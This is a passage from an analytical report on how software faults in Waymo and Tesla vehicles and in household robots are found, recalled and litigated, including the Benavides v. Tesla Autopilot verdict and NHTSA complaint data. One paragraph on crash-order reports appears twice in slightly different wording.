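That check became necessary because violations continued. Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the last cars did not receive it until November 17. But the total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so five more occurred in the eight weeks after the district's own letter. If about three of those weeks were school holidays, the rate fell from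 1.5 violations per school week to one, but five violations are too few to tell whether the update helped.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later violations. On January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

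The software had stopped the car correctly, and then a person in Michigan gave a wrong answer that sent it on. The November update changed how the cars weighed the risk of blocking a bus, so it may not have been able to prevent this violation. But Waymo also chose to let one person's answer override the stop, so a check of the software alone would miss part of the failure.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car and one behind it. Austin recorded thousands of such violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo has said its update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and told The Independent it had seen "material improvement". Neither claim can be checked against the violation counts, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would require knowing how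 often each group encountered a stopped school bus.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus violations the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations. The total number of violations is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

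The update could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it. The known fault lasted eight weeks before the update was complete, and the query opened nearly a year later. Suppose there were two violations a week before the update and one every two weeks afterwards. That would be 16 before and about 18 over the next 35 school weeks, so most would come after the update even though it had cut the rate by three quarters. But Waymo presented the update as a remedy, and a remedy should leave few violations of this kind.

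Waymo has since filed recalls before it had a final fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim measure. In a separate recall over cars that entered closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA wrote, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. Waymo can keep its taxis away from a hazard because it operates them itself, whereas Tesla has less control over when and where owners use FSD.

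Tesla now also has driverless taxis, which face a similar allegation. In September 2026, a member of the public petitioned NHTSA to investigate them for speeding in active school zones, submitting three video links as evidence. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which covers about 1,000 vehicles, the agency is still deciding whether to grant the petition.

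### Smart Summon: 97 crashes and no recall

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon moves a parked car to its owner, who controls it by phone and must watch for obstacles. Tesla intends the feature for parking lots and private property. NHTSA opened an investigation into it on January 6, 2025, after complaints and media reports of crashes, and closed the investigation on April 3, 2026.

NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among an estimated 2,585,000 cars. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards, often at the start of a session. The app did not give users a complete view around the car, so they could not always tell when it was about to hit something. No one was injured, and nearly all the damage was minor.

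Tesla released six software updates during the investigation, the first two nine days after it opened. Four helped cars detect a blocked camera, after two cars had driven into parked vehicles in snowy lots. Another improved how cars respond to moving gates, and the last, in November 2025, added a second method of detecting objects.

NHTSA said it closed the case because the incidents were few and low in severity, and it wrote that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* goes further, reporting that NHTSA determined the updates had adequately addressed the issues. The closing document contains no test of the updates and no comparison of incidents before and after them.

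NHTSA estimated the rate only as "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions. If there were two million sessions, the 159 known incidents work out to about one in 12,600, or 0.008%. The actual number of incidents is probably higher. The 17 complaints to NHTSA and the 142 reports held by Tesla add up to 159, even though NHTSA says it removed duplicates. Either it had already subtracted the duplicates from Tesla's count, or nobody who complained to NHTSA had also told Tesla. In the second case, each organization probably received reports of only a small share of the incidents.

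When the investigation opened, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the Standing General Order, according to Electrek. The lack of reports was not necessarily a violation, because a low-speed collision in a parking lot can easily fall outside the order.

### Whether a software update should count as a recall

The number of recalls is a poor measure of software faults, although recalls are the easiest public record to count. Tesla and Waymo changed software in all four of these cases.

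| | Vehicles | Known crashes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla rolling stops | About 54,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Waymo and school buses | 3,067 | 0 | Yes |
| Tesla phantom braking | 695,000 | 0 | No |
| Tesla Smart Summon | 2,585,000 | 97 | No |

Each decision whether to recall is defensible on its own. A car that passes a school bus could kill a child, and a car that bumps into a parking gate at walking pace almost certainly won't. But the number of recalls depends on judgments about danger, how hard NHTSA presses and what a company agrees to file. The 2023 FSD recall also counts as one, though it covered four different behaviours.

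When Tesla issued that recall, Elon Musk objected to the use of the word for an over-the-air update, calling it "anachronistic and just flat wrong." He has a point about how people hear it. News of a recall of two million cars suggests two million workshop visits, but most owners only had to let the car install an update. Frequent notices that require no action may also lead owners to ignore the ones about a battery that could catch fire.

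A more serious objection is that companies might delay useful improvements, or avoid describing them as safety measures, if any change that made a car safer could bring a recall and bad publicity. Companies update this software often, and many changes make a car somewhat safer without correcting a defect.

A manufacturer must notify NHTSA of a safety defect, however easy it is to fix. After Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights but did not file a recall, the agency wrote to the company in October 2021 that a manufacturer must file one if its update mitigates a safety defect. In its 2025 letter about FSD, NHTSA asked Tesla to say for each relevant change whether it would file a recall and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons.

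A recall also makes it easier to find out whether a fix worked. Because Tesla's Autopilot update was a recall, Tesla had to report how many cars had installed it, and NHTSA could open a recall query into whether it was adequate, as it has now done with Waymo. For Smart Summon, NHTSA wrote that owners had received all six updates, but nobody has to report whether cars still hit gates. The mandatory recall report also makes the cause of a fault public. The Austin videos showed Waymo's cars passing school buses, and outsiders learned why from Waymo's report.

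On balance, the case for filing a recall is stronger, because Musk's complaint about the word "recall" does not apply to the record a filing creates. NHTSA's recall form already has a field for the type of remedy, which Waymo filled in as "Software". The agency could list software recalls separately, or rename them, and still require the chronology and the follow-up.

A new name for recalls would not settle which updates correct a defect and which are ordinary improvements. The company makes that judgment first, and NHTSA can question it only if the agency knows about the update and the problem behind it. In Waymo's case, the agency had a school district's letter and a list of 19 violations recorded by cameras on buses. Most intersections where a Tesla might run a red light have no comparable monitoring, and the public cannot know how many FSD updates since 2023 have corrected similar faults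 without a recall.

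## Benavides v. Tesla and the evidence from lawsuits

Companies write their own recall reports, but in a lawsuit a court can order them to hand over records and can require their employees to testify. Through this process, *Benavides v. Tesla* produced an unusually detailed public account of one Autopilot crash. The trial ended in August 2025 with a verdict of about $243 million against Tesla, which has appealed.

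### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ended ahead of him at a T-intersection with a stop sign. Autopilot's cruise control keeps to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

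Most of these facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Both sides agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet gave no audible warning and never braked. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot then shut off 1.65 seconds before impact with another visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

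McGee told the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds away at 62 mph.

### Defective design or a reckless driver

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. McGee settled their separate claims against him. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims against Tesla of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let their claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025).

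The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways. Drivers could use it on Card Sound Road, although the manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. It monitored drivers' attention by checking for hands on the wheel. Emergency braking did not respond to objects outside the car's lane.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee, who was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. The plaintiffs' experts had made concessions that helped this defence. Alan Moore agreed that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same intersection. Mary Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

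Tesla also said that the experts could not name a 2019 car with all the features they wanted. But one of those features alone might have prevented the crash. After a 2016 crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not respond. The 2023 Autopilot recall did not add this restriction either.

The most damaging evidence on driver monitoring came from McGee's record. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks out an inattentive driver. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot back on. On the day of the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Cummings thought the recall's suspension rule would probably have kept him from using Autopilot that day.

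It is less certain that a suspension would have prevented the crash. Drivers without Autopilot also reach for phones, and Cummings conceded that she could only speculate about what McGee would have done. But a driver who has to steer usually notices within a few seconds that the car is drifting, so McGee might have stopped reaching for the phone sooner or slowed down before reaching for it.

McGee's testimony supported both sides. He knew before the crash that it was his job to react to a stop sign. He also believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and Bloom cited this expectation as a reason not to treat him as solely responsible. NHTSA's published figures on Autopilot crashes show when drivers braked or steered, but not what they expected the car to do.

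### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the snapshot into an annotated video of what the software detected and where it planned to steer. The plaintiffs began asking for the data and video in May 2023. Tesla produced some camera footage and logs but maintained that McGee's car had never sent the complete snapshot.

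In fact, the car had uploaded the data within moments of the crash, and Tesla's servers had confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post story, that an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably also acted to delete the copy in the company's central database.

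Two months after the crash, David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, took the car's computers to a Tesla service center for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. Riso testified that a technician there told him the data were corrupted. The technician swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data that day and withdrew his account.

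The computers stayed with the Highway Patrol until the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, more than five years after the crash. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because starting it could set off automatic updates and overwrite the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it.

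Bloom ruled on the dispute in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla told her that it had searched its index by the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had sent nothing. The plaintiffs alleged a deliberate cover-up and asked her to rule for them without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She found Tesla negligent but found too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or destroyed data. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analyzing the data.

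A finding of insufficient evidence does not establish that the loss was an accident. The legal standard for the penalties the plaintiffs wanted was very high, and they had the data three months before trial, which weakened their claim of harm. Tesla's explanation is still plausible, because an ordinary search would have missed the files if a deletion removed only their index entry.

Each side thought the recovered video helped its case. The software marked the Tahoe at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had detected the danger, planned a path straight through it, and given no warning.

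A rough calculation helps to separate the two arguments, again assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. If a warning had sounded at 170 feet, McGee would still have hit the Tahoe at about 56 mph. If the car itself had braked that hard from 170 feet, it would have hit at about 15 mph. The plaintiffs also said that radar data in the log showed the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, and a warning at that distance would have given him just enough room to stop. But radar often gives false readings of stationary objects, so a detection alone does not prove that the software should have acted on it.

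NHTSA had found that the data from some crashes never reached Tesla and that poor labelling made others hard to find. In Benavides, Tesla received the data but told the plaintiffs, and in 2024 the court, that it did not have them. If NHTSA had asked for the same snapshot, it would probably have received the same wrong answer, with no hacker or computer from the wreck to check it against.

Evidence in the lawsuit also included a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that the car could drive itself. That share may not apply to American owners, but even a few percent of two million drivers is tens of thousands of people. Tesla also admitted that it knew of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver had Autosteer on shortly beforehand.

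### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reports of the verdict range from $242 million to $329 million because Tesla owes all of the punitive damages but only its share of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses.

| | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages, Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensatory damages, Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
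| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

The $329 million total comes from Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, and the estate's $59 million is that total minus the other two awards.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that evidence about the missing data, Elon Musk's statements and other crashes had unfairly turned the jury against it. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom had decided that neither the data dispute nor Musk's statements could justify punitive damages. But she let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed it knew Autopilot was defective. This looks like one of Tesla's better arguments, since Bloom had found no deliberate cover-up.

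Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups also filed briefs supporting the company, arguing in part that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led one of those briefs, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

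The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part of the award. A Florida appeals court had already refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case that Tesla calls materially identical. If the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rest but capped punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, as the three states ask, Tesla would owe about $170 million. The ruling could also affect later cases. If the court decides that the crashes in NHTSA's reports were too different from McGee's for the jury to hear about, plaintiffs will find it harder to show that a company knew about a problem.

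### A trial Tesla won and a case it settled

Tesla won *Molander*, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In *Huang*, a driver died when his Tesla hit a concrete highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum just before trial.

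All three drivers had done something clearly wrong, but in *Benavides* the people suing were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most states, a plaintiff who bears most of the fault recovers nothing. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla in such a state, he would have received nothing under the same 67% to 33% split. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so a long run of cases without a damages award is weak evidence about whether Autopilot contributed to their deaths.

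By August 2025 Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, Thadani and Siddiqui report. The settlements don't show that Tesla was at fault, since a company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more, or a strong one because it fears what a jury would see.

### What settlements and seals keep out of view

Courts commonly let companies mark documents as confidential while the two sides prepare for trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers can read them but usually can't publish them, and often can't send them to a regulator. Much of this material becomes public only if someone uses it in open court, and cases usually settle before that happens. A settlement may also forbid the plaintiffs to discuss the case.

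*Benavides* could easily have ended the same way. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister, Neima, said they turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential offer because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement proposal, according to Electrek (2026). If either side had accepted, few people would have heard of the snapshot, McGee's 23 strikeouts or the German survey. Bloom's ruling on the missing data was headed "Sealed Order", though anyone can now read it on a government website.

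NHTSA can still investigate despite confidentiality, because it receives carmakers' early-warning reports of death and injury claims and can demand documents. But the agency learns from a claim only that someone blames the car. Its investigators have to know that snapshots and strikeout records exist before they can ask for them, and the company then searches its own files.

That search can fail even when the documents are easy to find. In another wrongful-death suit, Electrek reports, a judge found that Tesla had not produced thousands of pages of internal records. A Tesla witness later testified that people could find them by clicking hyperlinks. Tesla then delivered about 123,000 pages four days before a hearing on penalties, and the judge called them "virtually useless".

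Outside experts may soon be unable to fill such gaps. Greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened access to its cars' data and that he could not recover a snapshot from a similar crash today.

Lawsuits over robot vacuums and mowers are even harder to trace. A scorched patio or a cut finger rarely justifies the cost of a trial, so most disputes probably end with a refund, an insurance payment or a private settlement. Any reports manufacturers send the CPSC about repeated lawsuits are confidential. Failing to find a court record is therefore weak evidence that nobody has sued.

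### Why a verdict is not a defect rate

The jurors in *Benavides* had to decide whether a defect in Autopilot's design or warnings had contributed to one crash. Like the jurors in the Toyota acceleration trial, they did not have to decide how often the defect contributed to crashes. Bloom told them to treat other crashes only as evidence of what Tesla knew, not as evidence that Autopilot was defective. Tesla's 33% share of the fault also applies only to this crash, so it does not show how often Autopilot causes the crashes in which it is on.

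The number of verdicts doesn't give a rate either. Tesla had lost one of three trials by August 2025, but those trials were a small, unrepresentative sample of Autopilot crashes. Many families never sue, and many lawsuits end in settlements.

Tesla's broader argument, however, depends on rates. Tesla says that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that holding it liable for those few would lead to more deaths by discouraging such features. Florida law partly allows for this argument, because one of its two tests for a defective design weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Under the other test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

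Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of cars would have 1,000 crashes a year without driver assistance. The system prevents 200 of them but causes 50 new ones because drivers stop paying attention, for a total of 850. The system makes driving safer overall, but its design could still be defective. If a stricter lockout prevented 40 of the 50 new crashes and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 810. But if it also annoyed some drivers into switching the system off, and 60 of the 200 prevented crashes happened as a result, the total would rise to 870, and Tesla would have been right to keep the existing lockout.

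Neither the verdict nor the public crash data supply these numbers. Tesla is in the best position to estimate them, since it records strikeouts and could compare driver behavior before and after the 2023 recall lengthened Autopilot suspensions. The recalled cars would give a much larger sample than any series of trials.

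## Which failures recur and how they were found

A trial like *Benavides* can explain one crash in detail, but only a comparison of many cases can show which failures recur. The table below gives the time from the first known report or incident to the recall of a household product, the opening of a NHTSA investigation of a vehicle, or, for Neato, the Italian authority's inspection. If a recall notice doesn't date any reports, the time is counted from the start of sales and marked "up to".

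| Case | Type of failure | How it came to light | Months to official action | Known harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool robots (three recalls) | Power | Reports to the makers | Unknown | 14 reports of property damage, one minor burn | Another model (Aiper) |
| eufy robot vacuums | Power | Anker's quality control | Unknown | None known in Canada | New battery |
| LawnBott mower | Blade guard | Owner's report, probably also an examination | Unknown | One person with minor cuts | Repair |
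| Husqvarna mower | Power | Reports to the maker | Up to 23 | Two fires | Update, some new batteries |
| STIHL mower dock | Power | Reports to the maker | Up to 74 | Two fires | Repair |
| DJI Romo vacuum | Security | A customer, researchers and, DJI says, its own review | No recall | Private video exposed | Server fix |
| Neato vacuums | Cloud | Complaints to a consumer authority | 5 | Lost functions | New robot or voucher |
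| Tesla phantom braking | Sensing | Complaints | 3 | No crashes identified | Updates, no recall |
| Tesla sudden acceleration | Disputed | Complaints and petitions | Unknown | Three deaths in complaints | None |
| Tesla Autopilot | Inattention | Crash reports, news, Tesla's data | 43 | 14 deaths | Recall by update |
| Ford BlueCruise | Inattention, programmed limit | Crash reports | 2 | Three deaths | None so far |
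| FSD in poor visibility | Sensing | Crash reports | 11 | One death | Case open |
| Tesla rolling stops | Programmed | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Recall by update |
| FSD traffic violations | Programmed or learned | Mostly complaints | Unknown | 23 injuries | Case open |
| Waymo and school buses | Programmed | News, bus cameras | 1 | No collisions | Recall by update |
| Tesla Smart Summon | Sensing | Complaints, news | Unknown | 97 minor crashes | Updates, no recall |

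The types overlap, and BlueCruise belongs under two of them because Ford deliberately set its 62 mph limit and relied on the driver to notice stopped vehicles. Power and charging faults appear only among the household robots. Inattention appears only among the cars, since only driver assistance depends on someone watching. The sensing faults mostly involve ordinary conditions, such as shadows, low sun, fog and snow on a camera.

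Failed fixes are the only type of failure that appears in both groups. Aiper replaced one pool robot with another that it later recalled, and DJI's first patch left the Romo servers open. Owners reported that FSD made lane errors after a recall that covered those errors, and Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after its fix. In all four cases, the failed fix was found because the people who had noticed the original fault, or others like them, were still looking. Nobody has to check again after a product recall closes, so a weak remedy for a rare fault could easily go unnoticed.

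### Complaints without crashes, and crashes without complaints

NHTSA received many complaints about phantom braking but knew of no crashes from it. For FSD in poor visibility, it knew of crashes but had received no complaints. NHTSA breaks down its incident counts by source, so readers can check whether other investigations follow the same pattern.

| Investigation | Owners' complaints to NHTSA | Manufacturer's reports | Early-warning claims of death or injury | Crash-order and media reports | Crashes | Crashes in owners' complaints |
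|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking | 1,182 | 25,731 | 0 | Not listed | 0 | 0 |
| FSD in poor visibility | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Autopilot | 12 | 259 | 10 | 421 | 467 | 12 |
| BlueCruise | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| FSD traffic violations | 44 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Smart Summon | 17 | 142 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 15 |

The same crash can appear in several columns. The row on traffic violations comes from the document that opened the case, before Tesla had answered any questions.

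Owners complained to NHTSA about 30 of the 591 crashes in the table, or 5%. Most of the Autopilot crashes did not appear in the early-warning claims either, but NHTSA lists 3 of the 13 fatal Autopilot crashes and both fatal BlueCruise crashes in those claims. That makes sense, because people are more likely to file a claim after a death.

The contrast between braking and poor visibility is still weaker than it looks from the raw numbers. NHTSA set up the poor-visibility case to examine collisions, so a driver who got no warning in fog but braked in time does not belong in its count, even if he complained. In the braking case, every unexpected slowdown counted. Leaving out incidents without a crash can greatly reduce a count, since they far outnumbered crashes in the reports for NHTSA's Ford case. Anyone could check the Tesla case by searching the public complaints about FSD for words such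 as "fog" and "glare".

Nine crashes are also too few to show that owners are unusually unlikely to complain about fog. If they complained about these crashes as often as about Autopilot crashes (12 in 467), there would be a 79% chance of no complaints. Even at the rate for traffic violations (3 in 14), the chance would be 11%.

The absence of braking crashes partly reflects the reporting rules. The crash order doesn't require companies to report a light bump from behind after a phantom slowdown in a Level 2 vehicle, but robotaxi companies must report even minor collisions. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents a NHTSA team's classification by type of the highly automated vehicle crashes that Espeland counted. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, the automated vehicle was in front. About 50 of these vehicles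 were slowing down with the automation on when they were hit. Many were probably braking for a good reason, so this is not a count of phantom braking, but it shows that companies can record such crashes when they have to.

Most complaints of sudden acceleration in Teslas involved a crash, so crashing does not in itself stop people from complaining. Those drivers blamed the car, while drivers who were looking at a phone or into the sun had something else to blame. Blaming the car therefore seems to predict complaints better than the severity of the outcome does.

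### What owners blame

Research on older complaints supports this. For the Toyota-funded study *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (2022), Ayoub, Wang and colleagues searched 440,999 complaints made to NHTSA from October 2015 to May 2021 for the names of driver-assistance features, and found 1,141 complaints that mentioned them. They trained language models to extract causes and effects from the text, then went through the complaints by hand. Complainants attributed 71.2% of the problems to the vehicle, 5.0% to the environment and 1.2% to human factors, and the rest had no clear cause. In the research papers the researchers also reviewed, human factors accounted for 48.1% of the problems.

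The 48.1% reflects what researchers choose to study, and the 1.2% depends on an odd classification, so neither percentage estimates what really causes the failures. The paper counts "inattentive driving" as a vehicle factor. About 28 of the Autopilot complaints have that label, and counting them as human factors would raise the human share to about 3.7%, which is still small. The paper's example of such a complaint describes someone else's driving rather than the complainant's own.

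Ayoub and colleagues also found both false alarms and missed hazards. False alarms most often led to hard braking (85 complaints), and failures to respond most often led to a collision (46). So some owners do complain when a system fails to react, if they expected it to.

The search probably missed some complaints because it could find only those that named a feature. The 1,141 complaints would not include one from an owner who wrote that "the car braked by itself" without mentioning cruise control or emergency braking.

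### Complaint statistics as an early warning

For failures that owners do blame on the car, statistics can help investigators spot a problem sooner. In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues searched more than two million complaints to NHTSA, from 1995 to October 2025, for unusual clusters. They aim to compare complaints about one part of a model, such as the engine, with the usual level for that part, so that a popular car does not look bad merely because many people own it. The printed formula seems to divide by the wrong total for this, though the description makes the intention clear. The method flags a cluster only if the excess persists over 180 days. It flagged 15,490 clusters, half of which had eight complaints or fewer.

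Jones and colleagues tested the method on General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. The method flagged 19 of the 24 recalled models an average of 7.4 years before their recall.

That result is encouraging, but it overstates how well the method works, because Jones and colleagues already knew which models had the defect and selected electrical clusters whose summaries contained the word "ignition". Some of these clusters began years before 2004, the earliest date they give for GM engineers' knowledge of the problem, and may concern other ignition trouble. They also could not check most of the 15,490 clusters against a confirmed defect, so the number of false alarms is unknown. An investigator with limited staff would need that number before relying on the method.

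Clusters of complaints about collision avoidance, lane departure and backing up have grown rapidly since 2020. They describe false warnings, unexpected braking, missed obstacles and features that switch themselves off. Jones and colleagues attribute the growth to the spread of these features, which is plausible, but they did not measure how many cars have them. They also found growth since about 2015 in the category "other or unknown", where many complaints describe several electronic systems failing together. A form with a field for the failed component works badly for software that controls the brakes, the steering and the screen.

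This kind of method can find a failure only if there is a cluster of complaints about it. It would have missed the poor-visibility crashes and probably the Autopilot ones, where 12 complaints were spread over several models and years.

### What the other channels pick up

A failure enters a record if somebody notices it, connects it with the machine, and has a reason to report it. Crash reports under the order capture inattention and poor sensing better than complaints do, because a car can transmit crash data whatever its driver thinks happened. They are weaker on causes because companies can redact the narrative. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ran into this obstacle in November.

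Crash reports under the order are better than complaints for detecting inattention and poor sensing, because a car can transmit data about a crash regardless of what its driver thinks happened. They are less useful for identifying causes because companies can redact the narrative. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, encountered this problem in November.

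*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) uses k-means clustering, a statistical method that groups similar records, on 2,703 reports filed under the order through July 2024. The data also list how a company learned of each crash, such as through remote data or the media. Counting these sources by company would show how much of Tesla's large share of the reports comes from its remote data.

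*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) agrees with NHTSA that the order's counts can't support comparisons of risk without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in automated driving with the mix in a national sample of human drivers' police-reported crashes. This works for every company that reports automated-driving crashes, including those that publish no mileage.

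In Wiacek's data, automated vehicles were the striking car in 3% of their two-car rear-end crashes. The share for cars as a whole is 50%, because each such crash has one striking car and one struck car. Either automated vehicles rarely run into the car ahead, or other drivers run into them unusually often, perhaps because they stop when people don't expect it. We can't tell which from the 3% figure alone, and it doesn't mean that automated vehicles have few crashes.

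Police reports add little information about automation. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) examines Texas, where officers can record a vehicle's level of automation. Of about two million vehicles in crashes between March 2023 and July 2024, officers recorded some automation for only 4,645, or 0.23%. About 500 of these (11%) were listed as Level 2, and the level was unknown for nearly half. Officers at the roadside usually can't tell what equipment a car has or whether it was on. No state records this equipment at registration, so the number of equipped cars is also uncertain.

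Testers, researchers and hackers can find hazards that owners cannot notice. They put dummy feet under robot mowers before any child was hurt, and one of them found the Romo flaw while the robots were cleaning normally. But they examine only what interests them, and their results don't show how often the devices cause harm in everyday use. Lawsuits can uncover companies' internal data, but only years later and usually after a death.

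Near misses are the largest gap in the records, because when a driver corrects a failure by the car, usually nobody writes it down. California collects reports of "disengagements" from companies testing automated vehicles, in which the automation switches off or a person takes over. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), a US transport department study, used these reports to list causes. Owners of privately sold cars file nothing comparable. *SAVeD* (2025) collects first-person social media videos of crashes and near misses involving driver assistance, which can show the order of events better than a short written account. However, people post dramatic clips, so the collection misses drivers who corrected a small drift.

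Some failures are hard to find through any of these channels. They include security flaws like the Romo's, behaviour that looks like ordinary human carelessness (such as a rolling stop), and harm to people who don't know that automation was involved (such as a driver who runs into a Tesla that braked for a shadow).

### Why household recalls are mostly about batteries

Five of the six CPSC recalls of pool robots and robot mowers concern batteries, chargers or docks. Six recalls is a small sample, and if power faults made up only half of the dangerous faults in these machines, at least five of six recalls would still concern power about one time in nine. But the eufy batteries, iRobot's dock in Canada and the British and Australian notices about pool robots fit the same pattern, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

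Batteries may simply be the main danger. A lithium pack can start a fire while everyone is asleep, whereas a robot vacuum that bumps into a person does little damage. Conventional cordless vacuums have had similar recalls, which also suggests that the battery is the problem. This explanation fits mowers less well. Mowers tested by Stiftung Warentest cut through a stick standing in for a child's arm, yet the only US recall over a mower's blade dates from 2008.

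Burns may also be easier to recognize as product failures than a device's bad decisions. A melted charger is physical evidence that a company can examine, and few owners think they caused it. Someone who trips over a robot vacuum is more likely to blame themselves, much like the drivers in the Autopilot crashes. This explanation is weaker for severe injuries, since parents will notice a badly cut foot. But they may blame themselves for leaving a child near the mower, and a regulator may hesitate to call a mower defective if it meets the safety standard.

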